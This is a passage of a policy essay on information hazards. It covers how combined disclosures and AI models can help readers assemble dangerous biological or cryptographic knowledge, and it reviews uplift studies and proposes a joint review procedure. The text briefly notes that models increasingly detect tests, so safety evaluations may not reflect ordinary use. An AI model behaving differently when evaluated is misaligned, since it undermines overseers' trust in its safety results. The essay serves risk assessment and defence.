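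This is only one message, and most people know it in translation. The author was proposing a weapons program, so he had a motive to stress how easy the enemy thought it would be. He also can't have meant literally that nobody in al-Qaeda had considered unconventional weapons before, since members had reportedly tried to buy uranium in the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden publicly called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998.

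American officials had been drawing attention to biological weapons. In 1997 Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television to dramatize the danger. The message doesn't identify the warnings its author had in mind, so nobody can tell whether quieter ones would have had the same effect.

The message is good evidence that public alarm influenced which weapons at least one terrorist leader wanted to pursue. It is much weaker evidence for the common claim that the alarm created the program, and it doesn't show that warnings made the program more capable. Al-Qaeda began work on biological weapons in Afghanistan, but it is not known to have produced a usable one before the American invasion in 2001.

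The message also gives little reason to keep threat claims vague. Its author mentioned the repeated claim that these weapons were simple to make, which is both vague and exaggerated. A more specific claim, that most groups would fail for lack of skill, might have discouraged him.

### Transcripts with parts missing

In April 2026 *The New York Times* printed parts of chatbot transcripts and withheld others in an investigation into AI and biological weapons. Excerpts are better evidence than a bare statement that a chatbot gave alarming answers, because readers can see some of what it wrote. But readers have to trust the newspaper and whichever experts it consulted about whether the withheld parts were accurate and whether they went beyond what was already public.

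Withholding an answer also works differently when a chatbot produced it, because the chatbot may give a similar answer to the next person who asks. The H5N1 data existed in only a few laboratories, and the journals could decide whether to release them. If a newspaper withheld a chatbot's answer but printed the question and the model's name, readers could try to get the answer themselves, unless the company had already fixed the problem. The question and the model's name may therefore need as much care as the answer. An editor who explains that a passage is too dangerous to print also implies that someone competent thinks it might work.

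### Four statements and one unnamed algorithm

The clearest recent example of separate publishers narrowing down what a secret could be comes from cryptography. On December 2, 2026, American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. The agencies did not name any algorithms. Within three days, a British official, a newspaper and the companies had each ruled out at least one possibility.

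Two days before the announcement, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind newer, "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. Many people assumed the agencies meant this attack. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, corrected them on December 3. He told journalists that the new discovery was valid and concerned other algorithms, but declined to name them or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

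The same day, the *Financial Times* cited two people familiar with the matter as saying the discovery had not broken RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). On December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the official post-quantum standards.

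| Date | Source | What the source confirmed | What the source ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2 | US agencies | The discoveries affect some encryption now in use | An immediate and widespread threat |
| December 3 | Britain's cyber agency | The discovery is new and valid | A link with Anthropic's published attack |
| December 3 | *Financial Times* | The companies shared their findings with the government | A break of RSA-2048 |
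| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses are mathematical | Damage to the post-quantum standards |

No entry in the table identifies the affected algorithm. Soghoian (2026) explains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that today's web relies mainly on two families of algorithms, RSA and elliptic curves, for its security. If the weakness affects something in wide use and isn't in RSA, elliptic curves are the obvious candidate. A reader needs at least two of the sources to reach that conclusion. It isn't certain, because the newspaper's sources were anonymous and the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that both families were affected.

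The cryptographer Valsorda (2026) had reached a similar conclusion within hours of the first announcement. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, he compared the statements with technical guidance that the National Security Agency (NSA) issued the same day. The guidance told operators to look for a list of algorithms that included the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA or certain larger curves. He inferred that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin interpreted the guidance in much the same way and added that AI systems had apparently made no progress against RSA.

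Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less convinced. The NSA's earlier guidance had already preferred RSA and the larger curves, so he would have expected the same list with or without a new attack. The disagreement is about how much the list should change a reader's mind, and Bayes' rule makes it precise:

odds after seeing the list = odds before × P(list if the curves are weak) / P(list if they are not)

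If the NSA would have published the list whether or not the curves were weak, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. If instead it was certain to publish the list when the curves were weak, but had only a one in four chance of doing so otherwise, even odds that the curves were weak would become four to one, or 80%. Hurst's objection is strong against the list alone but weaker against the later combination, because the report about RSA gives a separate reason to suspect elliptic curves.

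None of this enables an attack. Anyone who accepts Valsorda's inference knows roughly where a weakness is, but still needs a mathematical method that human experts had not published in decades of study. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods. They also withheld the exact timing of the discoveries, which might have helped a rival estimate the work involved. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness.

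For a rival with a comparable AI model, though, narrowing the search could shorten the work. The two companies acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States were also doing such research, and gave this as a reason to replace the old encryption quickly.

The narrowing helped defenders too. Valsorda could recommend moving away from particular curves first, which he couldn't have done from the announcement alone. People without his training had much less to guide them. Bitcoin, whose signatures depend on elliptic curves, fell about 15% in a day. Soghoian worried that panic would push organizations into a hasty upgrade that could take down important systems. As he understood it, the experts who knew the details had sworn to keep them secret.

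Officials and companies then had to calm people, mostly by ruling out possibilities, but each reassurance also narrowed the search for a hostile reader. By December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes that day's statements as an attempt to avoid repeating the confusion of the previous days. Biological threat claims have no comparable arrangement that covers companies, journals and foreign governments.

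### How much can a quiet twenty years prove?

No known attack followed the publications in these cases, but because such attacks are rare, this is only weak evidence that the people who objected were wrong. Suppose the yearly chance of some kind of attack is one in a thousand, and that publishing a paper doubles it. The chance of twenty years without an attack is then 96.1%, compared with 98.0% if the paper had no effect. A reviewer who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely would, after twenty years without an attack, still put the probability that the paper doubled the risk at 49.5%.

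Years without an attack are better evidence against large effects. If the paper had raised the yearly chance of an attack to one in ten, twenty years without one would have a probability of only 12%, and the same reviewer's belief in that effect would fall from 50% to 11%. The years since the milk paper therefore count against the idea that it gave many capable people everything they lacked, but they are almost no help in judging whether it made a rare attack slightly more likely.

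Even after an attack, investigators could attribute it to a publication only by showing that the attacker had read it and couldn't have managed without it. Hansen's letter shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from independent work with the same public sources. The al-Zawahiri message is unusual because it records what someone claimed to have learned from his enemies, and it survived only because a reporter happened to buy the computer that held it.

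The known cases are also a biased sample. People remember disputes in which somebody objected loudly and the information came out anyway. They rarely hear of papers that authors quietly dropped, or of combinations that nobody noticed. The government protected the Nth Country design, and people know of it mainly because the government allowed two facts about the experiment to be public.

Some effects short of an attack are easier to observe. Researchers can measure how long outsiders take to reconstruct a withheld fact. Hansen took about six months, and Valsorda, if he is right, took less than a day. Researchers can also see whether defenders responded. Cloudflare moved its target for completing the switch to post-quantum encryption from 2029 to 2027, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved theirs from several years away to the first half of 2027. If the companies name the affected algorithms, anyone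 can check how much the separate statements revealed.

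## Does AI make scattered information easier to assemble?

The Nth Country physicists spent three person-years turning public documents into a bomb design. Part of that work was finding the right documents, judging which to trust and seeing how they fitted together. Scattered facts are fairly safe as long as this work takes a lot of effort. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make all of it easier.

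Suppose an amateur historian wants to reconstruct the floor plan of a demolished theater from letters and invoices in forty archives. She needs 60 hours to find the documents, 25 to select the reliable ones, and 15 to connect them into a plan. A language model might cut these to 5, 15 and 10 hours, reducing the total from 100 hours to 30, although the facts are no more public than before. Someone with only 40 spare hours, who would previously have given up, could then finish.

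The Amazon-led study *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same worry about weapons, that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgment a non-expert needs to turn "dispersed information into a coherent plan of action".

Whether a chatbot adds to the risk depends on how much work it saves, even if it only repeats what is already online. The historian's model, for example, gave her no new information. In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon because they gave no new information, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). This common argument doesn't account for the work a model saves, which has to be measured by experiment.

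### The reader who knows everything public

Quist wanted officials to imagine a highly qualified reader who knew every related public fact. Few real readers are like that, but developers train language models on much of what is public, so an ordinary person with a model might come closer to being that reader.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested this in 2024, when he and other scientists were about to publish a 299-page report on a biological danger that all of them had at first doubted. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes how he asked twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew about the report, to predict the danger from what was already public. Each had an hour. Ten could use both Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two could use only web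 search.

The ten people with the model averaged about 28 on a 100-point scale, and the two without it averaged about 43. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36. Two people are far too few for a comparison, but the model clearly hadn't enabled the ten who used it to do what Quist's reader does.

Esvelt then questioned the model himself, trying not to give away the answer, and its summary scored 80. He kept asking it for examples and to reconsider its answers, whereas most of the participants had accepted its mistaken first assertions. So the model could connect the facts, but only for someone who already knew the conclusion. Esvelt admits he may have leaked hints. The model is also two years old, and today's models are much stronger.

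A threat claim could give a reader some of the awareness that Esvelt had, though much less of it, since he knew the whole argument and a claim in broad categories only points to a subject. But as models get better at working out the rest, such a claim becomes more useful to the reader.

### Answers on paper

RAND published an early controlled comparison in January 2024. It randomly assigned 15 teams, 45 people in all, to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The teams with a model did not score significantly higher. Gupta and colleagues give the p-value as 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the study is now mostly of historical interest. With only 15 teams, it could also easily have missed a moderate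 effect from those models.

Results on written tasks look different with newer models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only ordinary web search, while others also had several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, partway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with web search alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

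That number is a ratio of odds, so it slightly overstates the gain in accuracy. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The novices with AI still got most answers wrong, but they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had tried, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, where participants scored 53% with it and 58% without it. The researchers had given every participant the key published paper for this set, and they suspect that the task therefore tested reading rather than searching. If so, much of AI's benefit on the other sets came from making information easier to find. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, some models refused to answer, and the models had not received the paper.

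Participants with AI still seem to have found it hard to select the right information. About 83% tried to check the models' answers, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. On many problem sets they did worse than the best model working alone, so they either asked poor questions or failed to recognize good answers.

Gupta and colleagues set a harder task, writing a complete plan. For the biological part, they recruited people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. One group planned without a model, another had a model from the start, and a third planned without one and then revised with one. This let the study measure help with writing a plan separately from help with improving one. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

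The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, and confirmed material uplift only in the radiological ones. The biological result doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues. Each correct answer raises a quiz score, but a plan can still fail at its weakest stage, so people may answer many more questions correctly without producing a much better plan.

In the newest trial, from November 2026, Reflection gave novices either an early version of its Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and asked them to write a plan for a hazardous biological task (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The sample was small, with one outlier, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but a comparison between two models can't establish that, because both might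 help equally.

Reflection's choice to measure Beam against Kimi K3 is still important because it treated a downloadable model as part of the public baseline. A publisher who does the same has to ask what a compilation adds beyond both the facts readers can find and the compilation a free model would write for them.

### At the laboratory bench

None of these tests required anyone to do laboratory work. In 2025 the research group Active Site ran a laboratory trial much larger than the Los Alamos pilot, which involved ten employees. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers explains that AI systems had begun to beat experts on biology tests, but nobody knew whether novices could use them to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

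*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, they attempted five harmless tasks in a fully equipped laboratory without an instructor. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks.

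Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters surveyed before the trial had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it.

The group with AI did better on smaller measures. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. More people in the AI group than in the other group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a moderate hindrance, to 2.62.

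So few people finished that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI gave no help, though it is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not have a very large effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, and those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

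Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, explain part of the result differently from many readers, who took it as proof that laboratory work depends on skill no chatbot can supply. With colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, they went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, which began with a selection step that participants did entirely on a computer.

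Sixty people with AI got as far as requesting materials, and 12 completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having selected correctly, which suggested that most failures came from poor hands-on work. But many of the 56 had requested extra materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people made a wrong selection in their final attempt and four more chose the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded in the lab, so the success rate at that stage was 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

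The models had often given bad advice at this step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might show more uplift. The 41% may overstate novices' skill, since people who selected correctly may also have been more careful in the hands-on work. Still, what looked like a lack of skill in this task was partly a failure to pick the right pieces out of a collection, and better models make that kind of selection easier.

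The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported stronger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for one laboratory procedure as those with only the internet. AISI's internal studies also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model. That statement is compatible with the Active Site result, where a few people succeeded with AI and a few without it. Measuring how much the model contributed to the success requires a comparison group.

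Novices may also be the wrong group to focus on. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Half of the Active Site participants came from biological fields, though they had little laboratory experience. On the one task with enough successes to check, participants with more biology experience did not clearly gain more from AI.

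### How much protection does tacit knowledge give?

Peppin and colleagues argued in December 2024 that information is only an early part of the path to an attack. A malicious actor also needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and they cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the required skills and access. They found that the existing studies were small, often vague about methods and mostly dependent on a single contractor. Every study that compared AI with the internet either found no significant effect or did not report whether its effect was significant.

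Two years later, their argument about written tasks is out of date, since Zhang and colleagues found a large and statistically significant effect. Their argument about physical barriers has held up much better. The Active Site participants were given a working laboratory and a stock of materials, both of which an attacker would have to obtain, and nearly all of them still failed to complete the core tasks.

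Other specialists think that people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists, 2026) objects that the term covers every kind of laboratory know-how, and that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. The Active Site trial partly supports this. Its designers expected one task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the participants without AI managed it. But only 6.6% of the same group completed all three core tasks. Novices can evidently learn some laboratory skills from public sources in a few weeks, but most still fail when they need several at once.

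Machines may also supply part of the skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment, so the person making the request needs less practical knowledge. But people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with breakdowns, and Turner notes that the work doesn't show novices could do anything dangerous with it. The laboratory's staff now hold the tacit knowledge, and they can refuse a request.

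### Why better evidence is hard to get

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use proxy tasks, harmless substitutes that call for similar abilities. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn that performance on a proxy doesn't always predict performance on the real task. They want researchers to measure how similar the tasks are and test whether results on one predict results on another before drawing conclusions about danger.

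A proxy that closely resembles the real task gives better evidence but is more hazardous to describe, so outsiders tend to know least about the most informative tests. Zhang and colleagues, for example, left operational details out of their paper. They still call it a potential attention hazard because it publicizes that novices can draw on a model's expertise.

Bengio and colleagues describe the result as an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in measures that don't work if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. That is a much weaker finding than showing that the models do help, and news reports can easily confuse the two. Models have also become more likely to detect tests, so a reassuring result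 may not reflect how they behave in ordinary use.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose comparing people alone, AI alone and people with AI. They define uplift as

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

By this measure, uplift was about 3.5 on the written problems and 0.8 on the main laboratory outcome. They suggest making studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, such as a fivefold improvement. The Active Site trial is evidence against an effect that large. But a fivefold threshold may be too high, since a doubling could matter a great deal if many people were trying.

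### What does withholding still protect?

When scattered information is easier to assemble, each new fragment a publisher releases becomes more useful to a hostile reader, who can easily combine it with everything else available. But withholding a finished combination protects less, because the reader's AI model may produce it anyway.

Suppose a harmful picture needs five facts, and four are public. If somebody published the fifth, some interested readers would complete the picture on their own. Publishing the assembled picture would give it to every interested reader, so withholding it stops only those who would not have completed it themselves. If AI raises the share who would complete it from 10% to 70%, publishing the fifth fact does seven times as much harm, and withholding the assembled picture stops 30% of interested readers instead of 90%. A careful publisher should then worry more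 about releasing the missing fact and less about assembling facts that are already public.

An even better model might infer the fifth fact from the other four. This table uses invented percentages to show what share of readers end up with all five facts.

| Reader's tools | Four facts public | All five public, but scattered | Assembled picture public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 10% | 100% |
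| AI that can connect facts | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| AI that can also infer the missing fact | 60% | 80% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the fifth fact adds only 20 percentage points, compared with 70 in the row above. Better AI therefore makes a new fact more dangerous up to a point, then less dangerous as readers stop needing it.

A software experiment has measured something close to this. Some developers of biological AI tools, which scientists use for work such as designing molecules, publish a paper about a tool but keep the program private, partly to prevent misuse. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could rebuild three biological tools, one private and two openly available. The agents had no internet access, but they received training data, 12 hours of computing time, and either the full paper or only its abstract. The models were Claude Opus 5,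 GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T.

For the simplest tool, the private one, the agents roughly matched the original on the chosen measure with or without the full paper. For the next simplest, they averaged 92% of the original's performance with the paper and 84% with the abstract alone. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool under either condition. Publishing only the abstract would therefore have done very little to protect the two simpler tools. The average cost of an attempt ranged from about $13 to $31. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) concludes that reconstruction from limited public information may undermine safeguards against misuse.

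However, the agents may have had more information than the abstract. In 7 of the 72 attempts, an automated check found clear signs that a model remembered details from its training, and it found possible signs in another 17. Every agent also received the data. Withholding data may protect more than withholding descriptions, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues recommend studying that option.

AI makes information easier to assemble, but it also produces many wrong combinations, as the Active Site participants discovered. A reader with ten plausible answers from a model still has to find out which is right, and in biology that can require a laboratory. This makes official confirmation relatively more valuable. A company that withholds a summary any model could write, but announces that a particular route works, gives away the information that is harder to obtain.

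Nobody has yet measured the numbers in the table for threat claims. Researchers could do so with a harmless puzzle, such as the floor plan of an invented theater, so that no model could have seen the answer in training. They would randomly give people the incomplete set of facts, the full scattered set or the assembled answer, and let half of each group use a current model. If AI mainly helped people with the full scattered set, new fragments would be the greater concern. If it also helped people with the incomplete set, withholding a fragment would be becoming less effective too.

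To measure what confirmation adds, the puzzle would need a version in which some people also learn that their answer is correct. Researchers would have to include both novices and people with relevant training, and repeat the test as models improve. The test would still measure only what readers can work out, and laboratory trials would be needed to find out whether they could act on it.

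## How can publishers and reviewers judge what combined disclosures reveal?

Publishers usually have to decide what to release without experimental evidence of what readers could work out from it. Two American organizations have written tools for these decisions. The tools are useful for a single piece of research but don't include a method for judging several documents together.

### Two existing tools

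The older tool is *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, a set of questions from 2007 by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the federal board that later reviewed the bird flu papers. "Dual use" research is work that people could use for harm as well as good. The board asks reviewers whether the information would pose a threat only if someone combined it with other information and, if so, whether that other information is already available.

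The answer to the second question can change as more information becomes public. Lewis and colleagues consider one piece of a puzzle less hazardous when more of the other pieces are unknown, and they advise reviewers to judge the current hazard and forecast how it may change.

A reviewer who finds a risk that needs managing then has three decisions to make.

| Decision | The board's options |
|---|---|
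| Content | Publish as written, add context, or publish a modified version |
| Timing | Publish now, or wait until an agreed condition is met |
| Distribution | Give it to everyone, to selected people who need it, or to nobody |

Publishers can combine these options. For example, a company that found a weakness in its safeguards could publish a summary now, show the details to a government evaluator, and release them to everyone after fixing the problem. The board wanted any restriction to be a rare exception.

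The tool has two gaps in how it handles the mosaic effect. The board meant it for research that someone has already judged to be of concern, not for every poster and abstract, so the harmless-looking half of a dangerous pair might never reach a reviewer. The questions about combination also appear only in the board's list for assessing research, not in its separate list for assessing a particular paper or talk.

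The newer tool is for RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms with 26 questions in all. The project leader fills in the first form alongside the proposal, usually in less than half an hour. The second takes about an hour and is due within eight weeks of the project's start. The leader fills in both again at the end of the project, before publication.

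The project leader scores the likelihood of harm from 1 to 5, and its impact from 1 to 5. A five-by-five grid turns the two scores into one of four risk groups:

| Risk group | What the center would normally do |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous details, such as methods |
| High | Share the results only with selected people |
| Critical | Not do the research |

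A project with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2 would be in the intermediate group. In difficult cases, the center's leaders can convene a review board of inside and outside experts. The board is independent, but it only advises the leaders, who make the decision.

The framework doesn't address how information accumulates across documents. Atanda and colleagues ask whether a project could amplify an existing hazard, so a careful leader might mention earlier work. But the framework doesn't require anyone to compare the project with the center's other projects, and two projects that each score low could still reveal something together. Institutions may choose to keep a log of past decisions for revising policy and training staff.

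The scoring scale could also hide the risk added by combining documents. Atanda and colleagues warn that likelihoods of 0.01% and 1% can fall in the same bin. A second document could therefore make an attack a hundred times as likely without changing the score. They recommend estimating expected harm directly for unlikely but very grave events.

### A joint review in six steps

The procedure below combines the board's questions about availability, RAND's scoring and record-keeping, and Quist's well-informed reader. Nobody is known to have tested it in this form.

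1. List every disclosure in the report, its appendix, the press material and the organization's earlier publications, including talks and blog posts.
2. State the public baseline on a given date, including what a freely downloadable AI model can assemble from public sources.
3. Assume an expert reader who knows the whole baseline. Then check whether any item would matter more to someone less skilled.
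4. Score the hazard of each item alone, and then of the items in combination.
5. If a combination fails, find the element whose coarsening removes the most hazard for the least loss of testability.
6. Record what the organization released, what it held back and why, so that the next review can start from there.

The fourth step could become impractically long because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of items. Five items form 10 pairs and 26 combinations of two or more. Twenty items form 190 pairs and over a million combinations of two or more.

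Releasing more information rarely makes the total hazard smaller, so if the whole set passes, reviewers can assume that every smaller combination passes too. If the whole set fails, they can judge it again with each item left out in turn. If the set passes without an item, every dangerous combination must include that item. For five items, this takes six judgments instead of the 26 needed to check every combination of two or more.

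The shortcut relies on reviewers noticing the danger when they look at all the details at once, which is hard with a long list. Checking some pairs of details separately can therefore help, starting with actor and stage, usually the most revealing pair.

### Five disclosures and one bad pair

Suppose a company has tested whether its AI model helps beginners with four harmless tasks, each standing for one stage of an attack. It plans to release five pieces of information. Reviewers score the hazard that each would add to what is already public, from 0 to 10, and have agreed to accept a total of up to 4. All the details and scores are invented.

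| Item | Where it appears | Disclosure | Hazard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Report | Participants had science degrees but no laboratory training | 1 |
| B | Report | The threat is an attack with a known agent and more than 50 casualties | 0 |
| C | Report | The average score was 40% without the model and 55% with it | 1 |
| D | Appendix | The scores on each task, numbered 1 to 4 | 1 |
| E | Press material | A key showing which stage each numbered task stands for | 0 |

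Every item passes easily on its own. In nine of the ten pairs, the hazard score is the sum of the two items' scores, which is at most 2. But D and E together score 6, because the key turns four anonymous scores into a list of the stages at which beginners still fail. By the interaction formula, the pair adds 6 − 1 − 0 = 5 points beyond the two items' separate scores, and the whole set scores 8.

In the joint review, reviewers find the problem by leaving out one item at a time. The set still scores 7 or 8 without A, B or C, but it scores 2 without D and 3 without E, so the problem must involve both D and E.

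The company doesn't have to withhold either item completely. The reviewers compare four changes and also score the loss of testability from 0 to 10.

| Change | Hazard of the whole set | Testability lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 |
| Describe participants only as "people with some scientific education" | 7 | 3 |
| Leave out the task scores | 2 | 5 |
| Leave out the key | 3 | 4 |
| Say only that tasks 1 and 2 tested knowledge, and tasks 3 and 4 practical skill | 4 | 1 |

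The last change is the best. It describes the stage less specifically, which brings the set of disclosures within the limit. It also removes very little useful information, because outsiders can still check whether the model helps more with knowledge than with practical skill. Describing the actor more vaguely would remove more useful information and barely reduce the hazard.

Suppose the company had already published the key in a blog post last spring. Leaving it out of the press material would no longer help. The task scores, which had a hazard of 1 before, would now add 6 and fail on their own. The company would have to change the appendix instead, perhaps by giving one average for the first two tasks and another for the last two. That might bring the hazard down to 4 again, but it would reduce testability more, say by 2, because readers would lose the separate results.

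If the task scores had come out first, publishing the key would add 5, even though the key scored 0 alone. If both were already public, the company would add only the effect of putting them side by side, such as saving readers a search.

The sixth step matters because a journalist may call next year to ask what task 3 was, and the press officer will have no reason to think the answer is sensitive unless somebody wrote that down.

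### Do reviewers agree?

The example depends heavily on one judgment. If the reviewers had given D and E together a 2 instead of a 6, the whole set would have scored 4 and passed unchanged. Reviewers can partly guard against this by scoring separately before they talk, but that only helps if somebody takes their disagreements seriously.

There is little evidence on how often human reviewers would agree. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, an article from 2014, reports a lack of systematic data on how often formal reviews had found worrying research and what reviewers had decided, and says people tended to assume reviews were useful. The biosecurity board was divided over one of the revised bird flu papers, which suggests that well-informed people can disagree about the same manuscript.

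*One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes two reviews by investigators at the US National Institutes of Health. One flagged 2.9% of 3,444 progress reports from 2009 as having dual-use potential. The other used a stricter category and flagged 1.6% of 734 research registrations from 2004 to 2008, about a dozen projects. On closer review, the investigators decided that nobody could readily use any of those projects to harm the public. So a first screen need not overwhelm reviewers, but the figures don't measure how many hazardous projects it missed.

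When reviewers flag so few documents, the percentage of documents they agree on can be misleading. Two reviewers who each flagged 2% of documents at random would agree on about 96% of them (0.98² + 0.02²), nearly always because neither had flagged the document. Researchers therefore use measures that correct for the agreement expected by chance, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

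Journals have more experience judging such disclosures than AI companies do, but their experience is limited. Holtcamp describes a survey of 400 randomly chosen life-science journals, which David Resnik and colleagues published in 2011. Of the 155 journals that replied, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor apparently misunderstood the term "dual-use policy" to mean using two different methods of peer review.

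Those figures are now about fifteen years old, and policies have become more common at leading life-science journals. Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021) still wrote in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* that only a minority of journals had such a policy, but they relied partly on the same survey. They were also unsure whether peer review reliably catches these risks.

Under the publisher Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, editors may require a separate peer review of the dual-use risk, decline a paper, or remove one they have already published. But *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, from 2018, reports that editors facing disputed papers on enhanced viruses almost always published them in full, usually after asking for more detail on safety and often with an editorial about the benefits. Musunuri and colleagues mention a few exceptions,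 including a journal that published two papers in 2014 without key genetic sequences.

Even with all this, an editor wouldn't know what a paper would reveal when combined with one in another journal. Much research also reaches the public without going through an editor. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022) cites an analysis which found that 68% of preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review, did some screening or moderation before posting. When an AI company posts a report on its own website, it has only its own reviewers to check it.

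### When several publishers hold the pieces

A paper that one journal declines can appear in another or on a preprint server. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarizes a September 2025 meeting at which journal publishers and editors discussed the weaknesses these alternative routes create and called for more consistent ways of assessing risk.

In a 2016 paper, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each release something on their own, the one who most underestimates the danger decides for everybody. Suppose five publishers hold the same hazardous fact, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes it is

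1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

If the five reviewers agreed to follow the majority, at least three would have to make the mistake, and the chance would fall below 1%. But their errors won't be fully independent, because biosecurity reviewers tend to have similar training and read the same papers, so the benefit of voting would be smaller.

Giving every publisher a veto is not a good solution either. By the same arithmetic, if each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless fact dangerous, the group would suppress it 41% of the time.

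The mosaic effect makes the problem harder because the publishers hold different facts. Suppose the company in the example releases the numbered task scores, and the contractor that ran its tests releases the key. Neither has underestimated the hazard of its own item, and a vote on either item alone would approve it, but they don't know each other's plans.

A shared register could show what other organizations plan to disclose about the same biological test. Before releasing anything about a test, each organization would enter the test's name, the elements it planned to describe, in how much detail, and a contact person. If one organization planned to release task scores and another planned to release task descriptions for the same test, the registrar would ask them to talk. AI companies have no known register of this kind.

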